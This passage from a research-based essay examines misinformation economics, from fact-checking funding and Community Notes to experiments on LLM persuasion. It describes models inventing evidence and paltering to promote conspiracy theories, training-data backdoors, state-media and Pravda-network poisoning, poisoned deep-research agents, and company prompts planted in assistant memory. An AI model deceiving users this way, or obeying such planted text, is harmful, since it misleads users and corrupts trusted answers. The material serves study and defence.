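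The mechanism depends on the question being hard. If the new option worked 80% of the time, fewer than 1% of the small studies would make it look worse than the old one. The mechanism also assumes that policymakers don't know who is selecting the evidence. Audiences sometimes do know, as when doctors discount company-funded trials, but the tobacco companies' research body funded independent scientists partly to keep the results from looking like the industry's own.

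### How much do these campaigns change?

The campaigns that researchers have been able to measure mostly had small effects on votes. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and checked which Russian posts had appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no effect on political attitudes among about 1,200 users over a month in late 2017.

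Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) estimated that if seeing a false story were as persuasive as seeing a television campaign advert, the false stories in their database would have changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. Kalla and Broockman (2018) found that ordinary campaigning also has little effect. They combined 49 field experiments on direct contact such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and their best estimate of its average effect on whom people chose in US general elections was zero.

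These results don't rule out an effect in a very close election, and a few weeks of posts may be a poor guide to years of exposure. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared parts of Ukraine that could and couldn't receive Russian television, and found that reception raised the vote for pro-Russian parties, mainly among people who already leaned pro-Russian.

People seem easier to influence on technical questions they can't judge for themselves. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told some of their 2,167 American participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, which raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Almost all of that gain disappeared when participants then saw a misleading petition supposedly signed by thousands of sceptical scientists. The study measured beliefs just after people read the messages, so it may overstate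 the lasting effect.

Many of the claims that do damage are accurate. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on vaccine stories with data on how many Americans saw each one on Facebook in early 2021. They estimated that stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points on average. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines lowered it by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much, mainly because far more people saw them. One of the most viewed was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, a claim that fact-checkers could hardly have rated false.

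### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations are mostly small. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies organisations that follow its code of conduct, surveyed 141 of them for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). About three-quarters had budgets below $500,000, and 17% had $1 million or more. If each had the minimum for its budget band, their budgets would total about $36 million a year. The true figure is higher, perhaps much higher, because the top band has no upper limit.

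Fact-checkers' money comes mainly from grants and from the platforms they check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active worldwide, were then in Meta's programme, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The International Fact-Checking Network found that Meta's share of the average organisation's revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. The closure of the US foreign aid agency, USAID, also cut funding for media in many countries. In all, 45.3% of the organisations reported lower revenue, 38.3% cut staff, and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. The share checking claims about elections and politics fell from 95.6% to 87.6%.

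Fact-checking has grown over the long run, from about 180 projects at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024, before falling to 437 by June 2026, as Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census*. The growth after 2016, when many people began to worry about online falsehoods, suggests that funders respond when they think the stakes have risen. But they can also withdraw quickly. In 2025, more than 30 projects stopped and 10 started.

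Even a well-run organisation can check only a small part of what people say. During the UK's 2024 election campaign, the charity Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring the media and reached about 217 verdicts, or about five a day over six weeks, according to its *A system under strain* (2026). Professional checks are also slow. In the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after the false narrative first appeared, according to a figure cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

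### Volunteers on X

X, formerly Twitter, relies on its users to check claims. Under its Community Notes system, volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. Readers see a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X's main scoring model estimates how generous each rater is and which side they tend to take, and gives a note credit only for support that these two things don't predict. A note needs a score of 0.40. Laprevotte shows that the scoring also treats each note as if it had started with about nine ratings of zero, so the score is

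*r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

where *r* is the average unpredicted support and *k* is the number of ratings. A note with an *r* of 0.6 needs 18 ratings and one with an *r* of 0.5 needs 36. This stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it leaves many good notes waiting. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the main model. A third of them had enough support per rating and simply too few ratings. Among the older ones in that third, 44% received no further usable ratings after their first day.

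X published about 11% of the notes that volunteers wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in*.

Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while posts get half of their reposts in about 6.25 hours. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts have already happened when the median note appears. Studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduce reposts by 45 to 62%. Applied to the remaining 13%, that reduction would prevent 6 to 8% of a typical post's total reposts. Notes can prevent more if they appear early or if the author deletes the post.

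The more polarising a subject is, the less likely an accurate Community Note is to appear, and national elections are a leading example, according to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2% of published notes later disappeared, more often when the post was about politics or health or came from an influential account. Once a note is visible, people who usually agree with its author rate it up and people who usually disagree rate it down, which can push it back below the threshold for publication.

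Manipulators can exploit the same weakness. In Laprevotte's simulated attacks on the existing system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five coordinated accounts could get only 4.0% of their chosen notes published. Requiring agreement between opposing groups makes false notes hard to publish, but it also gives each group a near-veto over true ones.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the number of people writing notes levelled off in 2024 at about 40,000 a month, and that newer authors give up sooner than earlier ones did. The top 1% of authors wrote 36% of the helpful notes. Arora and colleagues point out that AI tools have begun to write notes too, which makes rating notes the main bottleneck.

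The same volunteer effort could help more readers if sites reused each other's notes. Arora and colleagues took 340 false or misleading claims that had received notes on X during one week in May 2026 and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a rival site. For nearly half of the 916 matching Bluesky posts, X already had a helpful note when the post appeared, but Bluesky readers could not see it.

### Why Wikipedia copes better with disagreement

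Wikipedia also depends on volunteers who disagree, and their disagreement seems to improve its articles. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated editors' political leanings from whether they mostly edited articles on conservative or liberal subjects, then compared the mix of editors behind each article with its quality on Wikipedia's own scale. Teams that combined committed editors from both sides produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. The pattern was strongest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science.

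They attribute this to mixed teams arguing longer and more about substance, and appealing more often to Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality. The study didn't assign editors at random, so popular subjects might attract both committed editors and careful work. It also measured the quality of whole articles, not how quickly editors removed particular falsehoods.

A rater on X can reject a note without offering anything better, and readers then see no note. Wikipedia editors have to agree on some wording, because the article stays visible while they argue. But they can take weeks, which is too slow to correct a rumour the day before an election.

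### Do readers try harder when more is at stake?

Readers could make up for the lack of checkers by checking claims themselves. Voters gain so little from studying the issues that most reasonably don't bother, but a patient choosing a treatment or an investor choosing a fund has more to gain. The question is whether their extra effort makes their beliefs more accurate.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, tested whether higher stakes reduce common reasoning errors among 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that people often get wrong, such as estimating how likely something is from both new evidence and how common it is. Some could earn about $1.30 for a good answer, and others about $130, more than a month's income for many of them. The larger payment made them spend about 40% more time on the questions, an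 elasticity of time with respect to stakes of about 0.07, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The students could not look anything up or ask an expert, as a patient with a serious illness could.

Searching online to check a news story doesn't always help people judge it correctly. Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that asking people to search online before judging recent news articles made them 19% more likely to believe false ones. Searches for a false story often return low-quality sites that repeat it.

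Payments improve accuracy when people know the right answer but have other reasons to give a wrong one. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) offered Americans up to $1 for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. The offer reduced the partisan gap in their answers by about 30%, mostly by making people more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other party. It had less effect on their belief in false headlines. High stakes may therefore reduce wishful or partisan answers more than honest mistakes.

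### Which budgets follow the stakes?

Industry spending on false claims probably follows the stakes most closely. A tobacco company that sells ten times as many cigarettes has ten times as much to lose from a warning, and it keeps the whole benefit of delaying one. Advertising income grows with audience size, which only sometimes reflects the stakes. Government spending depends on political aims. It is so small compared with the value of influencing another country's election that governments could easily multiply it, so the small measured effects of these campaigns may be a better protection than their cost.

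Most checking effort responds less to rising stakes than the incentive to distort does. Fact-checkers' income depends on a few donors and on platforms whose interests can change, as Meta's decision showed. The number of volunteers writing notes on X has levelled off, and readers with much more to gain think only a little longer. Platforms' own enforcement has grown more. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that five weeks after they bought fake engagement, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that delivered it, compared with 13% in their 2024 test. Removal rates ranged from 96% on VKontakte, a Russian social network, to 4% on TikTok.

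In the contest model, if the checking budget is fixed, the truth's chance of winning halves each time the distorter's potential gain quadruples. This assumes that extra spending keeps persuading people. That apparently wasn't the case for Russian posts about the 2016 election, so a larger budget might have had little effect. The prediction is more worrying for technical questions, where audiences rely on experts and a company needs only to delay a decision.

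The tobacco case also shows that lawsuits can eventually correct such a campaign. US states had been paying to treat smokers through public health programmes, so each bore enough of the harm to justify an expensive lawsuit. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states, agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and closed the research body they had promised in 1954. The correction was in proportion to the stakes, but it came 44 years after the advertisement.

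## Does AI persuasion favour true claims over false ones?

Fact-checkers and volunteers are slow partly because a good correction takes time to write. An LLM can write one in seconds, but it can write a misleading argument just as quickly. This speed helps the truth only if there is a *truth advantage*, meaning that people find arguments for true claims more persuasive than arguments for false ones.

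In the contest model, suppose truth-seekers can afford only a tenth of the arguments people hear, so the truth prevails 10% of the time. If LLMs then make arguments so cheap that both sides can put their whole case to everyone, budgets stop mattering and the result depends on how convincing each case is. The truth prevails two times out of three if its case is twice as convincing, and half the time if the two cases are equally convincing. Half the time is better than 10%, but it would be a loss for truth-seekers who used to have the larger budget.

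### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then chatted for several minutes with an LLM instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the LLM to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

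In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance. The standard GPT-4o did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards hardly mattered, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

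Participants didn't seem to penalise the LLM for misleading them. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information than those who heard the case against one. Their trust in AI also rose more in the first experiment.

One result did favour the truth. Arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind completely. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

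Corrections also worked. After the conversation, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its original level. But among people who had heard only the case against their theory, it ended 12.1 points below, so hearing the false case first may have had a lasting effect. The correction also came within minutes, from an AI that could see the whole conversation, whereas Community Notes on X usually come much later, if at all.

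### Telling the AI to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against one, belief fell by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy, often because it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model made far fewer false claims but was still 64% as persuasive as the standard model. It selected true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, which is called *paltering*. Propagandists do the same when they share only the genuine studies that suit them. An instruction about individual claims can't fully prevent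 this, because each claim may be true.

The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their usual safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence. Averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, belief rose by 20.1 points when they promoted a theory and fell by 20.3 when they argued against it. Claude raised belief the most, by 23.2 points, although 41% of its claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model evidently didn't need to make more false claims than the others to be more persuasive.

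Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory only 21% of the time. More often it argued against the theory, and sometimes it refused outright. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't follow such instructions, but the other three developers hadn't.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude and Grok promoted a theory,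 the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance, and Gemini's promotion had no clear effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they privately believe, since sharing a falsehood can harm their reputation. That would slow the spread of false claims from person to person, but it wouldn't restrain a manipulator with a network of fake accounts.

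### Why AI arguments persuade people

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the reason that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs by removing possible causes one at a time. Their 2,193 participants were mostly firm believers, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100. In the first of two experiments, an ordinary conversation with an AI arguing against the theory lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about the same when the researchers did any of the following:

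- told participants that the AI would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- instructed the AI to inform people, not to persuade them
- told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies.

The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about half the effect. But when the researchers told the AI to argue without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons for believing was about 79% as effective as a full conversation.

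If AI persuades mainly by presenting facts, true claims should have an advantage because they usually have more evidence behind them. But people can't easily check during a conversation whether a factual-sounding claim is true.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 LLMs on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. The LLMs were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale. Telling an LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point.

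The methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were mostly accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were mostly accurate under other instructions, but 62% were when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They also estimated that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

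The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where telling an AI to stick to the truth removed most of its power to promote falsehoods. The topics may explain the difference. Both sides of a dispute about taxes or housing can find plenty of true facts to cite. Someone defending a false conspiracy theory has fewer, and has to invent the rest or mislead with true ones. If so, permission to lie would matter most when the claim being defended is plainly false.

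Safeguards in the leading commercial models may not stop a determined manipulator. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Anyone running such a system can leave out the instruction to be accurate.

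### Do people learn which assistants to trust?

People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how reliable it is and discount its advice accordingly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked them to imagine the Earth at the scale of a billiard ball and say which of the two had the smoother surface. They then discussed five of their answers with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

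The third experiment was the hardest test for the assistant. The fifth question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About 200 students had these conversations. The table gives the percentage who gave up their correct answer:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
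|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Feedback made people much more wary of an assistant that had misled them, but it didn't fully protect them. In the first experiment, 61% of those who had just seen the assistant make four errors in a row still followed it on a question they were unsure about. Without feedback, people in that experiment followed a consistently wrong assistant at least as often as a consistently right one (48% versus 38%, a gap that could be chance). In the second experiment, nobody received feedback, and the final question was one participants were unsure about. On that question, 89% followed an assistant that had always been wrong and 90% followed one that had always been right.

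The 67% in the table points to a risk in feedback itself. Those participants had good reason to trust the assistant, and it then talked two-thirds of them out of an answer they had been almost certain of. A manipulator could exploit this by being accurate on questions that people can check and lying only on the few that matter to it. It would then be using trust it earned when little was at stake to mislead people when a lot was.

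Participants also struggled to tell why an assistant was wrong. They rated it almost equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

Outside the laboratory, the quality of feedback varies widely. Someone who asks an assistant about tomorrow's weather finds out the next day whether it was right, but someone who asks about a diet or a pension may wait decades for a result that many other things will also have affected. Political claims and conspiracy theories may never get an answer that everyone accepts. Prediction markets give better feedback because each contract eventually settles, though the disputes on Polymarket showed that contracts do not always settle correctly.

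### When does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an LLM disagreed with the participant, who couldn't have inferred from its past record whether it was right. The LLM persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The gap was about 1 point among people who were initially 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were initially 90% confident, because confident people were harder to persuade when they were right than when they were wrong.

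The advantage of true answers also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when they could discuss them. When the assistant stated an answer without giving reasons, they accepted 25% of the true ones and 32% of the false ones. Explaining a false answer and responding to objections may expose what is wrong with it.

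Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared LLMs with people who earned money for persuading quiz takers, who in turn earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Their accuracy was 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. With human persuaders, the figures were 78.0% and 62.4%. A quiz taker who heard equal amounts of honest and dishonest argument from Claude would get about 69% right, which is no better than working alone.

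Claude was nearly twice as persuasive when honest as when dishonest, measured against the number of people it could have moved. About 30% of quiz takers would have been wrong on their own, and honest arguments corrected roughly 41% of them. About 70% would have been right, and dishonest arguments misled roughly 22% of them. Because there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix, Claude's lies still lowered scores by more (15.1 points) than its honest arguments raised them (12.2 points).

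Put side by side, the results conflict less than they seem to:

| Setting | Persuasion toward the truth | Persuasion toward a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people were unsure about, standard GPT-4o free to invent evidence | Belief moved 12.9 points | Belief moved 11.9 points |
| The same, but told to use only accurate claims | Belief moved 11.0 points | Belief moved 4.6 points |
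| Reasoning questions, person 50% confident | 83% persuaded | 82% persuaded |
| Reasoning questions, person 90% confident | 77% persuaded | 60% persuaded |
| Quiz with pay for correct answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% of wrong answers corrected | 22% of right answers lost |

The conspiracy experiments admitted only people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues also found no truth advantage among such people. Many of the quiz takers in the paid experiment probably already knew the answer. Prior knowledge seems to protect people more than any ability to recognise a false argument.

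That protection is limited. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know. Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who reported expertise in a subject were not.

Part of the truth's usual advantage may also come from people being bad at lying. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human persuaders won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. They did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected themselves. GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. Replacing human persuaders with LLMs might therefore remove a disadvantage that mainly affected liars.

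Earlier models had some of the same handicap. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right, almost always when it was arguing for a false answer. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused most of these concessions.

Feedback teaches people whom to believe, though it doesn't make a true argument more convincing. As Liu and colleagues' quiz went on, Claude's success with false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with true ones barely changed. People who had caught an LLM arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong also followed it less afterwards. Jones and colleagues' participants resisted some false claims too, but without feedback they didn't become more suspicious of the assistant. This difference may be because only Liu and colleagues paid for correct answers, or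 because Jones and colleagues asked harder questions.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and usually heard one AI argue one side of a question. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants talked with the AI for nine minutes on average, think the main obstacle to persuasion outside the laboratory is that few people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot. People also normally hear from the other side. Structured debates in which a second AI answers the first may favour the truth more than one-sided persuasion does.

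The effects also partly fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o about a political issue, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had kept 36 to 42% of the initial change in their opinions. In an earlier study of firm conspiracy believers, the reduction in belief lasted at least two months.

The effect of AI persuasion on an election depends on how many voters it reaches. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris in about six minutes. That is a large effect by the standards of ordinary campaigning, but if only one likely Trump voter in a hundred had such a conversation, the average shift would be about 0.04 points.

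Persuasion could reach many more people if it came from an assistant they already use for other things, because whoever controls that assistant, or the web pages it reads, wouldn't have to find an audience.

None of these experiments varied how much was at stake. The nearest evidence on how audiences respond to higher stakes comes from the experiment in Nairobi, where a hundredfold larger payment made students think longer but barely improved their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest what a manipulator with more to gain could achieve, since their most persuasive combination moved opinions 69% more than the average one and nearly doubled the share of inaccurate claims. A patient or an investor with a lot to lose could respond by checking what the AI told them. Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both barred participants from looking anything up, so we can't tell from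 their results how much checking would help.

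## Can interested parties distort what AI systems say?

A company or government that wants to change people's minds can try to change what existing AI systems tell their users, rather than build a persuasive chatbot. These systems learn from text on the web, and many also search the web or read documents while answering, so anyone who can publish text has some chance of influencing them.

The reward for planting a claim grows with its audience. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google showed an AI-written answer above its ordinary results for 51.5% of representative searches. Suppose a supplement company earns $20 per sale, and one in 1,000 people who read a recommendation buys the product. Praise in a forum thread with 5,000 readers is worth $100. If AI answers repeat it to 500,000 people who never open the thread, it is worth $10,000, though the post costs no more to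 write. In the contest model with a fixed checking budget, making the gain a hundred times as large cuts the truth's chance of prevailing to a tenth of what it was.

A developer can correct a distorted answer for everyone at once by stopping its system from using the bad source behind it. But the developer bears only part of the harm from a wrong answer, just as Amazon bears only part of the harm from fake reviews.

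### Text used in training

LLMs first learn from enormous amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They planted documents in the training text that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase, a hidden behaviour known as a *backdoor*.

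With 100 planted documents, the backdoor didn't take hold. With 250, it worked in models of every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so they would have needed about 5,400 planted documents if the attack had depended on the percentage of training text that was planted. The attacker's effort therefore hardly grew with the model's size.

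The experiment tested a narrow behaviour, however. It used a strange phrase that appears in no ordinary text, whereas a false claim about a war or a medicine would have to compete with everything else the model has read about it. A backdoor also has no effect on people who never type the phrase, so it would be of little use to a propagandist. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

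Changing a model's ordinary answers probably takes more text, but governments can supply it. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for wording from media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained an open model, which had seen little Chinese, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

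Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers in Chinese and English to the same political questions, and they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Differences in what ordinary people write in each language could explain part of this. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far. But a state that adds text favourable to itself and censors its critics both increases distortion and reduces correction.

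Owners can also steer a model directly. According to Waight and colleagues, the developer xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it toward a particular political topic.

### Have pro-Russian websites changed chatbots' answers?

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers concluded that the articles were aimed at AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the false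 claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this interpretation. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of questions, had relied on obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while warning about the claim or presenting it as disputed. Nearly all the links came in answers to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the links to *data voids*, subjects on which good sources are scarce.

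In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found more Russian influence but little from Pravda. Of 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, and only two links led to the Pravda network. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Citing a source isn't the same as endorsing it, so the 18% and the 5% measure different things. The problem hasn't gone away, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July 2026 that chatbots including Gemini had cited propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions.

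Lawfare pointed out that propagandists can fill data voids, where good sources are missing, on purpose, so blaming the voids doesn't rule out manipulation. Riddle, a website about Russia, argued that the two sets of findings are compatible. The evidence fits better with propaganda succeeding where good sources are missing than with propaganda overwhelming them.

Newer models may have been trained on more of this material. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Being in the archive doesn't guarantee that an article will influence a model. Nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation were there in 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get a large Meta model to reproduce any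 of their content. The same model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine.

Developers can filter such material out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. But filtering by website misses copies on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites.

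### Marketing aimed at AI answers

BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated his invented achievements. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested more realistic subjects. Deep-research systems run many searches and write a report from what they find. For related questions, they often return to the same few pages, some of which anyone can edit. The researchers altered only what three open systems received from a search engine, not the web itself, adding about 13 words praising an invented business or product to a single page. The invention appeared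 in the reports in 22 to 37% of runs, depending on the system. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, one system recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

The systems that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote their reports with a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without publishing falsehoods. But Google's system took 12.1% of its citations from sites that publish users' posts, while OpenAI's took 0.4%, so the risk of distortion probably varies a lot between products.

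Blocking those sites stops this attack. Blocking them lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues think the score misses much of what forum users contribute. Software for detecting planted text did little better than guessing.

Companies seem to gain much less from rewording their own pages. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that rewriting a page barely changed its place in AI-generated rankings, but that a well-known brand name helped. Favoring known brands makes it harder for an unknown seller to reach the top by rewriting its pages, but it also disadvantages good newcomers and rewards anyone who impersonates a famous brand.

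AI answers also vary a great deal. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that repeating a request for shopping advice produced different products and new sources. ChatGPT and Gemini had only 5.4% of their displayed websites in common for the same question. One planted page therefore reaches only part of the audience, but the variation also makes distortion harder to catch, because a competitor or journalist who asks once may see an undistorted answer.

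Some companies try to influence the assistant's memory instead. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 legitimate companies, including health and finance businesses. The companies had placed the prompts behind buttons and links, typically ones offering an AI summary. Each prompt told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant and said that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour, but it gave no overall success rate.

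Google counts attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as spam, and sites that do this can lose their place in the results. Google made this explicit in May 2026, though the change only applied existing rules, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

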